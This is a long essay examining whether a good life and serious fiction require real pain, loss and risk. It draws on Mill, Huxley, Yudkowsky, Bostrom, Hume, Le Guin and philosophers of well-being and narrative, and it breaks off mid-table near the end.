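# Do meaningful lives and serious stories require real pain, loss and risk?

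## What is the argument that a good life needs real pain?

Many people would abolish cancer or famine but hesitate to abolish all pain. They suspect that a world without grief, failure or danger would be shallow, and that the people in it would have little to admire in one another and no stories worth telling. This suspicion has a long history in religion and literature, and philosophers now discuss it in debates about well-being, what gives a life meaning, and what advanced technology should be used for. Two of its best-known expressions are in a philosopher's memoir and a satirical novel.

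### Mill's question and the Savage's demand

As a young man, the English philosopher John Stuart Mill thought his happiness was secure. He had wanted to reform the world since first reading the utilitarian Jeremy Bentham in 1821, and he recounts in his *Autobiography* that his happiness seemed safe because he could always make progress towards this aim without ever fully achieving it. In the autumn of 1826, aged twenty and in what he calls a dull state of nerves, he asked himself whether it would be a great joy to him if every change he hoped for could happen at that instant. He realised that it would not. "I seemed to have nothing left to live for," he writes, and the depression lasted through the winter.

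Mill came to feel that the flaw in his own life must be a flaw in life itself. He wondered whether pleasures "no longer kept up by struggle and privation" would stop being pleasures if reformers succeeded and everyone was free and physically comfortable.

The episode supports that worry less than it first appears to. Mill asked himself the question when almost nothing pleased him, and someone in that state would probably say no to any good news he could imagine. He mostly blamed his education, which had drilled him in analysis and neglected his feelings, though he adds that winning some distinction too early had left him blasé. He also didn't recover by going back to privation. He was moved to tears by a passage in the memoirs of the French writer Marmontel, in which a boy whose father has just died resolves to be everything to his family, and this lifted the worst of his gloom. Two years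 later he read Wordsworth and found in the poems a source of joy that had "no connexion with struggle" and that every improvement in the human condition would make richer. The two cures support different conclusions, since Marmontel's scene is about bereavement, while Wordsworth taught him to find happiness in tranquil contemplation.

The Savage in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* (1932) has no doubt that a good life needs real pain. The novel's World State has removed most misery by conditioning its citizens from infancy and giving them a drug, soma, for whatever distress is left. The Savage, whose name is John, grew up outside it on a reservation, reading Shakespeare. Late in the book he complains to Mustapha Mond, one of the State's Controllers, that "nothing costs enough here", and asks whether there isn't something in living dangerously. Mond says there is a great deal in it, which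 is why the State makes everyone take a monthly treatment that floods the body with adrenalin and produces the physical equivalent of fear and rage. The Savage wants real danger instead, along with God, poetry, freedom, goodness and sin. Mond replies that he is claiming the right to be unhappy, and lists what comes with it, including cancer, hunger, typhoid and torture. After a long silence, the Savage says he claims them all.

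The details of this scene fit badly with the common reading of it as a defence of suffering. The Savage turns down the monthly treatment, which already supplies violent feelings, because it involves no real danger. Nothing on his own list is a pain. Mond, not the Savage, ties poetry and freedom to typhoid, though the Savage doesn't object.

Mond has an argument for the tie, at least where art is concerned. In the previous chapter he says that "you can't make tragedies without social instability", so people must choose between happiness and high art. Yet his government has also banned Shakespeare, restricted science and conditioned its citizens not to love anyone very much, so a reader may recoil from the World State for reasons other than the absence of disease. In a 1946 foreword, Huxley says the story's most serious defect is that the Savage gets only two options, an insane life in Utopia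 or a scarcely saner one in the village. If he were rewriting the book, he says, he would add a community of exiles who use science for human purposes.

### The two-premise argument

The AI researcher and essayist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2009), in *Serious Stories*, turned the suspicion into an argument with steps. He came to it through manuals on how to write fiction, which told him that stories need conflict or, in the blunter versions, that they are about people's pain and that every scene must end in disaster. As a young man he had concluded that a writer could not be expected to depict a truly good future, since no story could take place there. Later he wondered whether the lack of stories was itself a warning. If he could not think of one story he would want to read about some future, perhaps he would not want to live in it. The argument then runs roughly like this:

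1. If nothing ever goes wrong in a world, or nobody in it feels pain or sorrow, it holds no stories worth reading.
2. If you would not want to read about a world, you would not want to live in it.
3. So every flourishing life must have a little pain in it.

Yudkowsky examines this argument without endorsing it. He says that to do so he had to set aside a trained revulsion against Luddism and against theodicy, the religious project of explaining why a good God permits evil. He also doubts both premises. A story might need only striving, without pain, and people do not plan a life by the standards they use to plan a plot. He leaves the question open but admits he leans towards what he calls the path of courage, which would make people stronger and remove only the pain that destroys them.

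Even if both premises are true, the conclusion does not quite follow, because the premises are about worlds and the conclusion is about each life. The premises allow a world in which a few people suffer and everyone else reads about them, though few would defend that arrangement. The "or" in the opening premise also joins pain with things going wrong, and either can happen without the other. If stories only need things to go wrong, it follows that good lives must contain setbacks, but not that the setbacks must hurt.

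The conclusion also calls for only "a little pain", which is no reason to keep famine or torture, or to keep pain anywhere near its present level. Yudkowsky makes the related point that, since no one designed the world, it would be a remarkable coincidence if it held exactly the right amount of pain. Anyone who thinks it doesn't hold too much should consider whether it holds too little, which hardly anyone believes.

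### What the word "pain" runs together

Suppose a woman trains for two years to climb a hard alpine face with her oldest friend. High on the route a hold snaps, and she falls, breaking her leg and killing her friend. People would say she had been through something terrible, a phrase that covers at least seven different things here. The table defines each and gives a moment from her climbing life when it occurred without most of the others.

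| Term | Meaning | A moment when it stands apart |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | The effort or skill a task demands | She spends an evening working out a sequence of moves on an indoor wall, and enjoys it |
| Risk | A real chance of a bad outcome, whether or not the outcome comes about | She climbed under loose rock all last summer and came home unhurt |
| Failure | Not reaching an aim one has tried to reach | On an earlier attempt snow turned the pair back, and they walked down in good spirits |
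| Pain | An unpleasant bodily or emotional feeling, of any strength | Her fingertips sting after a good day's training, and she does not mind |
| Suffering | Pain or distress that a person minds and that persists or weighs on their life | Dread spoils the month before the climb, although nothing has gone wrong yet |
| Agony | Suffering so intense that it crowds out everything else or does lasting damage | After the fall she can think only of the leg, until morphine ends the agony and leaves the leg broken |
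| Loss | No longer having someone or something one values, whether or not it hurts | Her friend dies while she is unconscious, so she has lost her before she feels anything |

The separation is imperfect, because agony is an extreme form of suffering and anyone who fails must have risked failing. But plenty of suffering falls short of agony, and most risks don't end in failure.

Stakes also belong on this list. A person's stakes are the things she cares about and could lose, or fail to get, depending on what happens. Stakes therefore require caring and an open outcome, neither of which is an unpleasant feeling. A climber born unable to feel physical pain would have had just as much at stake on that face, her own life and her friend's. The Savage's demand for real danger is a demand for stakes. Many people who complain that a life with everything available on demand would be empty are also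 asking for stakes. People who care about something usually suffer when they lose it, so it may be impossible to have high stakes without sometimes suffering. But that has to be shown, and anyone who uses "pain" as a name for the whole list has assumed it.

### Four ways to need something

The word "require" is also ambiguous. When people say that some good thing requires pain, they may mean any of four relations between the two, and each calls for different evidence.

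People who say a good life needs pain sometimes mean that certain goods require it by definition. No one can convalesce without having been ill, or be consoled without something to be consoled for. No technology could supply these goods without the pain, because the words would no longer apply. But this kind of necessity can matter less than it seems to, since it would be odd to make someone ill so that she could convalesce. For any good that has pain built into it, we still have to ask whether people would want it for its own sake if pain were optional.

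A causal claim, by contrast, is that pain produces something that could in principle exist without it, as when people say that hardship makes a person patient. The Savage holds a view like this. He tells Mond that he has seen people in the village bear things patiently and act with courage, and he plainly thinks that their hard life and their God partly explain it. Psychologists can test causal claims, and the results may vary from one person to another. Causal claims also hold only for certain kinds of minds, so pain may not have the same effect if those minds change.

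Another argument is that people can notice or enjoy what is good only by contrast with something worse, an idea Yudkowsky takes from George Orwell. Mill's fear about pleasures kept up by struggle could be a claim about contrast, if he meant that only tired people enjoy rest, or a causal claim, if he meant that struggle maintains the capacity for enjoyment. His wording fits both readings, but they have different remedies. The memory of one bad winter, or a vivid novel, might provide enough contrast. A capacity that needs exercise would need it regularly, though the exercise might be strenuous without being painful.

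Lastly, pain may be the only means now available to some good end. Before surgeons began using ether in the 1840s, having a leg amputated meant agony, and it would have been natural to say that major surgery requires it, though it did so only until someone found another way. The pain that warns us of injury may be similar. Yudkowsky points to people with congenital analgesia, who have never felt pain and have to check themselves often for cuts and burns. Their trouble shows that pain is useful, but not that it is irreplaceable, and he guesses that an urge to avoid harmful things, without the intolerable feeling, would serve as well. Mond similarly says that people once needed years of hard moral training to become patient and slow to anger, and now they swallow two or three tablets of soma. Most readers will feel that the tablets leave something out, and that reaction helps test whether the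 effort was only a means. If patience is all that matters, soma is simply a better means than the old training. Anyone who thinks the effort also mattered in itself needs to say what it contributed.

These differences matter most to anyone with the power to change things. If pain is only the current means to a good, such a person has no reason to keep it once a substitute exists. If pain causes the good, or the good requires contrast with pain, whether to keep the pain depends on how far minds can be altered and whether altering them would sacrifice something else. Only goods that involve pain by definition would be permanently impossible in a painless world, and there are fairly few of them.

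### Meaning, happiness and moral goodness

Defenders of pain often say that a painless life would lack meaning, but they seldom claim that pain makes people happier. Meaning is what makes a life significant or worth caring about, and it is distinct from pleasantness.

The philosopher Susan Wolf (2007), in *Meaning in Life and Why It Matters*, draws the distinction from ordinary cases. She spends a depressing hour in hospital with her brother, who is irritable and in pain. She helps a friend get a sofa down two flights of stairs, at some risk to her back, and stays up all night sewing a butterfly costume for her daughter. She does these things out of love, and thinks they are neither good for her nor required by duty. On her account, meaning arises when a person loves something worthy of love and actively engages with it. Someone who adores doing endless crossword puzzles lacks a worthy object,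 and a person who is bored by everything she does lacks the love, however valuable her work is.

Thaddeus Metz separates meaning from happiness and moral goodness more formally in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Meaning of Life* (2007, last revised in June 2026). A person plugged into Robert Nozick's experience machine, which feeds its user whatever experiences she likes, could be perfectly happy, but few would call her life meaningful. Meaning also differs from moral goodness, since a scientific discovery or excellence as a dancer can add meaning to a life without making the person more virtuous. Metz notes that although the three ideas are distinct, it could still turn out that an unhappy or immoral life is always meaningless. That would be a further fact about lives, and it would need its own argument.

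Some philosophers think "meaning" is only a grander name for part of well-being, which is how well a life goes for the person living it. Matthew Hammerton's *The Good Life Paradox* (2025) takes this objection seriously because theories of meaning and theories of well-being list the same goods, including love, knowledge and achievement. Hammerton rejects several standard replies and proposes instead that the goods are the same but add up differently. Well-being depends partly on their balance, while meaning depends on their total. Charles Darwin's single-minded work gave his life enormous meaning, but he may still have been right to regret giving up poetry. The proposal is contestable because it is not obvious that such different goods can be totalled, but it explains how a person could reasonably trade some well-being for meaning.

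The defender of pain needs a trade of that kind. If a life can be meaningful without being happy, the fact that pain makes people unhappy does not settle whether it belongs in a good life. But Wolf's cases help the defender less than one might expect. Although all three involve discomfort, it does not seem to be the source of the meaning, and her definition of meaning does not mention it. If the hospital room were pleasant and the sofa were light, she would do the same things out of the same love. Her willingness to put up with discomfort on those days shows how much she cares.

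Wolf's definition does require activity. A person must create, protect, promote, honour or otherwise affirm what she loves, not just appreciate it passively. A brother's illness gives her something to do for him. If nobody were ever ill, and no friend ever needed help moving a sofa, people might love each other just as much but have far fewer occasions to act on it. This difficulty has nothing to do with pain as a feeling, and it may be harder to deal with.

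### The solved world

For most of history this was only a thought experiment, because nobody could abolish suffering. Mill had to imagine his reforms completed by magic. In *Deep Utopia*, Nick Bostrom (2024) considers how the situation might become real. He supposes that people develop superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, and that they do it safely and use it well. They would then reach what he calls a solved world, in which technology can meet every practical need without human effort. They could also redesign human nature.

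This goes well beyond the end of paid work. In a review of the book, Hammerton (2024) explains that Bostrom regards joblessness as "shallow redundancy", a problem that a good culture of leisure could handle. Deep redundancy extends to what people do for themselves. Nobody would need to exercise if tiny machines could condition the body overnight, or to study if an AI could edit new knowledge directly into the brain. Some wants would still go unmet. In the podcast episode *The path to utopia* (Clearer Thinking, 2024), Bostrom gives the example of two billionaires who each want the world's biggest yacht. But nobody's effort would be needed any more. He compares practical necessity to an insect's exoskeleton, which holds the soft parts together and gives them a shape, and he wonders what would become of human souls without it.

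The solved world also lets us consider separately questions that ordinary life ties together. At present, a person who wants to keep her child out of danger usually has to limit the child's freedom, and a person who wants to achieve something has to put up with the discomfort involved. With enough control over the world and the mind, someone could remove the pain but keep the difficulty, or remove the risk of injury but keep the risk of failure. Bostrom gives this as one reason to study such an extreme case, which he likens to a particle accelerator for finding the elementary parts of human values. His other reason is that civilisation seems to be nearing a point where it will have to choose what kind of future it wants. He told Clearer Thinking that if things go well, "somebody somewhere will need to make up their mind".

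Bostrom thinks that getting rid of the bad things in human and animal life might be reason enough to want such a future. But as he describes it, people can favour each improvement and still dislike the result. Almost anyone would agree to rid the present world of childhood leukaemia, because the world would simply be better without it. They would also agree to the next improvement and to many after it. Yet when people picture the world with all these changes, they often find that they would not want to live there. One of the changes may have removed something valuable without anyone noticing at the time. Or every change may have been an improvement, and people may be poor judges of a life so different from their own.

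## Do serious stories need characters who suffer?

Yudkowsky's premise that a world without trouble or pain has no stories worth reading grew out of advice to writers. *Serious Stories* quotes the science-fiction novelist Orson Scott Card as saying "Stories are about people's pain" and Jack Bickham, a novelist who taught writing, as saying "Every scene must end in disaster."

Yudkowsky's experience seemed to confirm these rules. As a child he couldn't write fiction because he let things go well for his characters, and reading Card corrected this. He thinks many authors return to the habit when they grow old or successful, and his examples include Robert Heinlein and Card himself. In the worst stories of this kind, the hero beats the supervillain with a snap of the fingers, or the villain apologises before the final battle and they become friends again. He compares reading them to hearing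 a fingernail scrape down a blackboard.

Most readers know the feeling, but these examples don't show that a lack of pain causes it. Even if the hero had spent three hundred pages in a dungeon, winning by snapping his fingers would be a bad ending, because nothing made the outcome doubtful. Bickham's "disaster" is also milder than it sounds. In his manual *Scene & Structure* (1993), it means that a character who enters a scene wanting something doesn't get it, or gets it with a catch. A woman who asks to borrow her neighbour's car and learns that it is at the garage has met a disaster in this sense. Bickham requires failure, which need hardly hurt, so Card's is the only rule that requires pain.

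### Why people enjoy sad stories

Literary history seems to support Card's view. Yudkowsky lists some of the most celebrated stories in their genres, including the *Iliad*, *Romeo and Juliet* and *The Godfather*, and asks whether any of them isn't tragic. In *The Distancing-Embracing model of the enjoyment of negative emotions in art reception*, Menninghaus, Wagner and colleagues (2017) say they know of no novel that dwells on twenty years of happy married life, though novelists describe adultery and unhappy love in great detail.

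It is odd that people enjoy stories about suffering. David Hume, in *Of Tragedy* (1757), remarked that theatre audiences "are pleased in proportion as they are afflicted", and considered two explanations by French writers. The abbé Dubos thought people so dislike having nothing to occupy their minds that even a painful passion is a relief. Hume thought this partly right, since onlookers in a gaming house crowd round the table with the highest stakes, even if the best players are elsewhere. But real distress would relieve boredom just as well, and people don't enjoy it. Fontenelle thought spectators never quite forget they are watching a fiction, and this softens their sorrow until it becomes pleasant. Hume replied that Cicero had delighted audiences with his account of a Roman governor butchering Sicilian captains, although they believed it was true.

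Hume concluded that the pleasure of tragedy comes from its eloquence. When delight in the telling is stronger than the sorrow, it converts the sorrow's force into more delight. When the sorrow is stronger, the opposite happens, and an eloquent speech about a dead child makes the parent's grief worse. Suffering therefore isn't enough to please an audience. Hume thought a good person passively enduring oppression made a disagreeable spectacle, and he complained about painters who filled churches with martyrs who suffer without acting.

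Menninghaus and colleagues argue that artists want to hold people's attention, move them strongly and be remembered, and that negative emotions are unusually good at all three. But these emotions are also unpleasant. On the Distancing-Embracing model, three kinds of background knowledge keep the unpleasantness at a distance. People know that they are dealing with art, so they are safe and can stop whenever they like. They know that it is a representation, usually of something far away or long ago, and without the smells and most of the sounds. If it is fiction, they also know that no real person has been hurt. This knowledge doesn't remove the bad feeling. In one experiment, researchers showed participants photographs of disgusting things and described them either as art or as material for teaching hygiene. People who thought they were seeing art felt more positive, but they were just as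 disgusted.

Distance explains why people can tolerate negative emotions in art, but not why they would want them. For that the model has five further mechanisms:

- **Contrast within the work.** Unbroken pleasantness becomes boring, so a mixture of good and bad feelings holds interest for longer. Menninghaus and colleagues expect appreciation to rise and then fall as an author adds more negative material, but they were proposing the experiment, not reporting it.
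- **Mixed emotions.** Sadness in a film often comes with the feeling of being moved, and horror comes with suspense. People who feel sadder during a sad film tend to enjoy it more, but this link disappears once researchers control for how moved they were. The case for suspense is weaker, because nobody had run the equivalent analysis for horror.
- **Beauty of form.** Researchers altered twenty sad and twenty joyful poems to remove poetic patterns of sound and repetition. With the patterns in place, the sad poems made readers sadder and also gave them more pleasure.
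- **Finding a meaning.** An audience can see a hero's death as worthwhile if it serves a good cause. *Neural correlates of aesthetic tragedy* describes a study in which people avoided upsetting material in ordinary form but were readier to look at it as art, apparently because they expected to gain some insight.
- **Genre.** Someone reading a fairy tale expects a happy ending, which makes the earlier misery easier to bear.

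The poetry experiment partly supports Hume. Eloquence increased the pleasure, but it doesn't seem to have converted the sorrow into something else, because the sorrow increased too. According to *Emotions of subject and object affect beauty differently for images and music*, critics of the distancing idea point out that listeners don't report finding the sadness in music unpleasant, in which case they have nothing to distance themselves from. Readers also vary a good deal. *Different routes to liking* found that sadness generally did little to increase a story's appeal to readers whose liking depended heavily on how interesting it was.

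All this explains how people can enjoy stories about suffering, but it doesn't show that stories need suffering. The finding about being moved suggests that sadness matters mainly because of what accompanies it. Viewers are moved by a farewell because it shows how much two people mean to each other, and a reunion or a wedding can show that too. In the film studies, joy increased enjoyment directly, rather than by making viewers feel moved. When researchers asked people to recall times they had been moved, the memories from real life were mostly joyful and those from fiction were mostly sad.

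### Why happiness is hard to write about

Yudkowsky also attributes this leaning to another lesson writers learn, that stories have to shout. A reader is so far from the events on the page that they have no effect unless they happen at about ten times their natural volume. Intense pain is much easier to produce than intense joy. A novice can cause terrible pain with one kick, while an expert might need hours to produce an equally strong pleasure. Yudkowsky doubts that anything could make a person feel as good as the instruments used on accused witches made them feel bad. He suggests that the great stories may be tragedies "because happiness can't shout loud enough" for a human reader.

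There is some evidence for Yudkowsky's suggestion. The French critic Charles Batteux argued in 1746 that art weakens every impression, which helps unpleasant subjects and harms pleasant ones. Menninghaus and colleagues cite an experiment with pictures that partly supports his claim. When researchers presented pleasant pictures as art, people rated their content as less positive but liked them no less. People liked unpleasant pictures more when they thought the pictures were art. But looking at a picture is very different from reading a novel, and no one has tested Yudkowsky's suggestion on stories. If he is right, tragedy dominates because of how present-day nervous systems work, and people with a greater capacity for joy might find a happy scene as gripping as we find a death.

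But intensity can't be the only problem, because a perfectly content and safe character would have no reason to do anything even if joy were as intense as agony. In a note to his essay, Hume observes that poets pass quickly over pleasant feelings, and he explains that complete joy comes with security and "leaves no farther room for action". Unlike a painter, who needs only one passionate instant, a poet has to keep finding something to happen next. The obstacle is security, though, and people can lack security without being in pain, as a chess player does in the middle of a close game.

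### What researchers find when they measure plots

Famous examples are a poor guide to what stories in general are like, so some researchers have used computers to compare large numbers of plots. The idea goes back to the novelist Kurt Vonnegut, who proposed in the 1940s that popular stories share a few emotional shapes. Andrew Reagan and colleagues tested it in a 2016 study, which also forms a chapter of Reagan's thesis, *Towards a science of human stories* (2017). They began with about 50,000 books on Project Gutenberg, a free online library of mostly older works, and narrowed them down to 1,327 works of fiction in English. They then scored successive stretches of each book by how happy or sad its words were, using a dictionary of ratings, and drew the result as a curve. Three separate statistical methods supported the same six shapes:

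| Shape | Usual name |
|---|---|
| Rise | Rags to riches |
| Fall | Tragedy |
| Fall, then rise | Man in a hole |
| Rise, then fall | Icarus |
| Rise, fall, rise | Cinderella |
| Fall, rise, fall | Oedipus |

Five of these six story arcs contain a fall, and the sixth starts low. *A Survey on Sentiment and Emotion Analysis for Computational Literary Studies* (2018) reports that the most downloaded were Icarus, Oedipus and man in a hole, the first two of which end badly.

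These results are weaker evidence about suffering than they seem. The method scores words, not events, so a cheerful description of a murder could register as a high point. A dip shows that the language has become gloomier, and a minor disappointment might produce the same shape as a massacre. Downloads are also a doubtful measure of success, because people download many old books for school. *Steering Emotional Dynamics for Art Therapy* (2026) reviews later research that links literary quality to how complex and coherent a book's emotional curve is. That curve tracks how feelings vary through a book, and a writer can vary them without making any character miserable.

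*Are Large Language Models Capable of Generating Human-Level Narratives?* (Tian, Huang and colleagues, 2024) avoided the problem with words by having trained readers judge how the main character's fortunes changed in synopses of recent films. Fortunes rose steadily in only 4.4% of the plots written by humans and fell steadily in 14.6%. The most common pattern was man in a hole. Setbacks are evidently close to universal in films, as Bickham would expect. But the classification doesn't distinguish a setback like losing a court case from one like losing a child.

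### Stories with little pain in them

Even if nearly all plots contain setbacks, it doesn't follow that they must. Critics of the rule that stories need conflict often point to kishōtenketsu, a four-part form that Japanese writers adapted from Chinese poetry. The writer introduces a subject, develops it, turns to something that appears unrelated, and then brings the two together. A traditional teaching example, usually attributed to the poet Rai San'yō, goes roughly like this: A thread merchant in Osaka has two daughters. One is sixteen and the other fourteen. Warlords kill with bows and arrows. The merchant's daughters kill with their eyes.

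No one in this verse is hurt, or even wants anything. The pleasure comes from wondering what the warlords are doing there. So surprise can serve some of the purposes that the manuals assign to conflict. But the verse is only four lines long and may not even count as a story. Pain is optional in kishōtenketsu, and a writer could, for example, make the turn an earthquake. The verse leaves open whether anyone could sustain a whole novel without pain.

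Ursula K. Le Guin challenges writing manuals in her essay "The Carrier Bag Theory of Fiction" (1986), citing one that describes a story as a battle. She takes up the idea that one of the first human tools was probably a container for gathered food rather than a weapon. She admits that people who gathered oats had less exciting tales to tell than people who hunted mammoths, and so the hunters took over storytelling. She thinks a novel is better understood as a bag that holds people and things in relation to one another. It can contain conflict, but conflict isn't its purpose. She describes her own novels as containing losses and failed missions. She objects to heroes and battles as the model for all fiction, but she never suggests leaving pain out.

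Le Guin's novel *Always Coming Home* (1985) describes the Kesh, a mostly peaceable people in a far-future California, through poems, recipes, plays and life stories. Much of it works with no villain and very little distress. But for the longest narrative, Le Guin brought in cruelty from outside Kesh society. In it, a woman leaves the valley to live with her father's people, who are warlike and keep women confined.

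Becky Chambers's *A Psalm for the Wild-Built* (2021), a short novel that won a Hugo Award, has no villain and no catastrophe. Dex, a monk in a society without war or poverty, travels between villages serving tea to people who want to talk about their troubles. Dex is good at this and well liked, but is still dissatisfied and can't see why. Eventually Dex heads into the wilderness and meets a robot that wants to know what humans need. The story still includes pain, both in the villagers' troubles and in Dex's discontent, without which Dex would never have left. That discontent lasts long enough to count as suffering, though it is nowhere near agony.

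### Striving, or something in doubt?

If Yudkowsky is right that a story needs only striving, not pain, then pain without striving should make a bad story, and striving without pain could make a good one. Hume's complaint about passive martyrs fits the first prediction. P. G. Wodehouse's books may be the best evidence for the second. His characters try desperately to steal a silver cow-creamer or escape an engagement, and seldom feel anything worse than embarrassment or fear of an aunt. Many readers think these books are great, but few would call them serious.

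*Pride and Prejudice* is a harder case for the hypothesis, because it is a serious novel whose heroine does little striving. Elizabeth Bennet doesn't pursue Darcy. She turns him down, then discovers that she has misjudged him and is ashamed of herself. *The AI Fiction Paradox* (2026) attributes the novel's success partly to genuine uncertainty about how its characters will change, although the change seems inevitable afterwards. Hume likewise advises anyone who wants to move a listener to delay the news, as Iago does when he makes Othello wait. Striving can keep an outcome in doubt, but so can a misunderstanding or a secret. In Tzvetan Todorov's theory of narrative, which *Retell, Reward, Repeat* (2026) uses to score texts, the essential ingredient is a disruption. This could be an unexpected inheritance as easily as an illness.

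Studies of fiction written by AI also suggest that uncertainty about the outcome matters more than misery. *AI-generated stories favour stability over change* (Rettberg and Wigers, 2025) examined 11,800 stories generated with a small OpenAI model and found that most resolved a minor conflict by returning to tradition. But a lack of gloom or striving can't be the whole problem. *StoryScope* (Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues, 2026) compared human stories with those of five newer models, and found that 88% of the stories by Google's Gemini had bleak and oppressive settings. The protagonist's own choices settled the plot in 69% of AI stories, against 46% of human ones. *Spoiler Alert* (Sui, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) had a model guess a story's ending a hundred times after each sentence. In the last fifth of the text, the guesses were still wrong 61% of the time for *New Yorker* stories but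 only 22% of the time for AI stories. It is less clear whether readers mind these differences. Five expert readers tended to find the less predictable stories more tense, but they rated only six stories. *I, ChatGPT* (Appel, Malecki and colleagues, 2025) gave 380 people a story by either a student or GPT-3.5, a model from 2022. The AI stories contained more positive emotion and absorbed readers less, which the analysis attributed to a lack of personal pronouns, but readers found them just as entertaining.

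If a long story needs an outcome in doubt, it probably also needs somebody who cares about that outcome. People who care about something uncertain are usually anxious or disappointed at some point, so Card is probably right that novels about people like us will contain some pain, at least if he counts shame like Elizabeth Bennet's. But this doesn't show that they must contain agony, and Austen needed only a village, some money worries and several people who were wrong about each other.

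People in a gentler world could also keep reading tragedies set in ours, since fiction doesn't require real people to be hurt. Yudkowsky wonders whether they would still care. As people removed more kinds of pain, *Romeo and Juliet* might seem like a relic of a forgotten world. That could happen, but modern readers care about the *Iliad* without ever having fought over a captured woman or a dead man's armour.

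## Does what makes a good story make a good life?

Yudkowsky's second premise, that people would not want to live in a world they would not want to read about, is false if taken literally. Most readers would probably give up on a novel about twenty years of happy marriage, but few would turn down such a marriage. Yudkowsky gives another counterexample in *Serious Stories* when he asks readers how long it has been since assassins last shot at them, and whether their lives seem emptier as a result.

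The premise may still be close to something true. People describe lives in the terms they use for plots, saying that someone peaked too early or turned things around in the end. Several philosophers think these descriptions identify something that affects how well a life goes. If they are right, a hardship might belong in a good life because of what comes after it.

### How the order of events could matter

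In *Well-Being and Time* (1991), David Velleman imagines two lives. One begins in deprivation and, after years of setbacks, ends in success and a peaceful retirement. The other begins with a blissful childhood and early triumphs, then slides into disaster and a miserable old age. Each moment in one life has an equally good or bad counterpart in the other. If the value of a life were just the sum of its moments, the two would be equally good, but Velleman thinks most people would prefer the first. Nor does anyone reading a biography treat the subject's happy childhood as a fixed amount of well-being that later events can't change.

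He thinks a life's value depends on how its events relate to one another, and that later years don't simply count for more. A politician who had to choose between ten successful years in his thirties and ten in his fifties, knowing nothing else, might not care which he got. But suppose his years of struggle could end either with an election victory or with a lottery win and early retirement. Even if he were equally happy either way, the victory would reward his struggle, while the lottery win would make it unnecessary.

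Velleman's best-known example compares two lives. In one, ten unhappy years of marriage end in divorce, and you immediately remarry happily. In the other, ten equally unhappy years lead to happiness with the same person as the relationship matures. Day by day you are just as well off in both, but you regard the bad decade as a dead loss in the first life and as the foundation of your happiness in the second. Velleman thinks the second life is better because its bad years are "not just offset but redeemed". He says the same about learning from a misfortune. Someone who suffers a tragedy might learn just as much by reading an encyclopedia afterwards, but the tragedy would still have been for nothing.

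Antti Kauppinen, in *Meaningfulness and Time* (2012), tries to work out which life stories are good ones. He ranks four lives, stipulating that all four contain the same total happiness:

| Rank | Life | What happens | Happiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hard Work | Maria gives up a school place to look after her family, studies at night and becomes a leading scientist | Rises |
| 2 | Noble Failure | Joan founds a clinic for the poor in Africa. Soldiers destroy it and kill the staff and patients, and she ends up in a dull night job treating refugees | Falls |
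| 3 | Sheer Luck | James, a night janitor, finds $10 million after a drug deal goes wrong and spends a decade enjoying Manhattan nightlife | Rises |
| 4 | Deterioration | Harry lives on his father's money until the father's pyramid scheme comes to light, then works as a night janitor and drinks | Falls |

Kauppinen ranks Joan's life above James's even though hers gets worse and his gets better, so he can't be valuing improvement for its own sake. He thinks a life is most meaningful when "challenging efforts lead to lasting successes" and each stage makes the later ones more fruitful. Joan's clinic failed, but what she went through there helps her care for traumatised refugees, whereas James's years as a janitor contribute nothing to his years as a playboy.

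Other people seem to judge lives in a similar way. According to *What makes a life meaningful?*, people's ratings of how meaningful a life was depended on both its parts and how they were ordered and fitted together. But the participants were judging other people's lives, as readers do.

### Does the shape of a life matter?

The hedonist Fred Feldman suspects that people who prefer the rising life are breaking the rules of the thought experiment. The two lives are supposed to contain equal happiness, but people may imagine that the person in the rising life gets extra pleasure from watching things improve. Or they may find that life more beautiful and wrongly conclude that it is better for the person living it. Kauppinen (2014), in *The Narrative Calculus*, replies that he still prefers the rising life however firmly he keeps the equal totals in mind, and that it is the one he would want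 for someone he cares about. Kauppinen is only reporting an intuition, but Feldman has to rely on intuitions too.

A later work, also called *Well-Being and Time*, takes a position between them, on which narrative counts only when it affects a person's experience. This may explain much of the appeal of redemption in real life, since people who have made something of a bad decade probably remember it with less bitterness. It can't explain Velleman's verdict on the two marriages, because he stipulates that they are equally good from day to day. Anyone who accepts this position should reject his verdict.

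Other philosophers agree that shape matters but deny that an upward slope is good in itself. Dale Dorsey (2015), in *The Significance of a Life's Shape*, compares two weekends. In one he has a wonderful Friday evening watching football with a friend, drinks too much, and feels dreadful on Saturday and slightly better on Sunday. In the other he starts with the hangover and ends with the football. Only the second weekend slopes upward, but Dorsey thinks this makes very little difference to how good the weekends are. He concludes that an upward slope is only a sign of something else valuable, typically a successful long project. If so, a low starting point adds no value by itself, and people can begin long projects in comfortable circumstances.

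Kauppinen agrees with Dorsey that an upward slope in a life has no value of its own, but he reports a difficult case suggested by the philosopher Elizabeth Harman. One gay man lives through a change from exclusion to acceptance, and another lives through the reverse. Neither helps bring about the change, yet the first life still seems better. Kauppinen tentatively answers that people who identify with a group share in its successes and failures. If that answer fails, improvement may have value of its own.

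In *Against Narrativity* (2004), Galen Strawson attacks a different idea, that people must see their lives as stories to live well. He calls himself an Episodic person. He knows he has a past and can remember falling out of a boat and seeing the water rush up, but he has no sense that his present self was there. He counts Montaigne, Virginia Woolf and Bob Dylan as Episodic too. He thinks such lives can contain as much love and loyalty as any other, and that insisting on narrative needlessly distresses people who don't experience life that way.

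*Spectator to One's Own Life* objects that Strawson relies mainly on a report of his own experience, and that a life like the one he describes would probably be fragmented and would certainly lack integrity. Kauppinen replies less combatively that the connections he values are facts about a life, whether or not anyone tells a story about them. If Strawson's early work made his later work better, his life has this kind of coherence even if he never thinks about it. That seems a good answer to Strawson, but it also means that people can't redeem their suffering just by finding a consoling way to describe it. The suffering must really have helped something later to go better.

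The wish to redeem the past can also lead people to choose badly. If success makes earlier misery worthwhile, someone has a reason to persist with a project merely because she has already suffered for it, which economists regard as the sunk-cost fallacy. Kauppinen partly accepts this reasoning, and thinks that a person who has studied philosophy for twelve years might reasonably prefer a job as a philosopher to a somewhat more satisfying life as a lifeguard. But someone could use the same reasoning to stay in a wretched marriage for another ten years.

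### Should anyone create hardship in order to redeem it?

Suppose the defenders are right that redemption makes a life better. Dorsey quotes a numerical example from the philosopher Larry Temkin that helps show how much follows from this. Temkin divides a life into five twenty-year periods and scores how well off the person is in each. The first two rows below use his numbers, and the third adds a life that is good throughout.

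| Life | First period | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rises from hardship | 10 | 30 | 50 | 70 | 90 | 250 |
| Falls into hardship | 90 | 70 | 50 | 30 | 10 | 250 |
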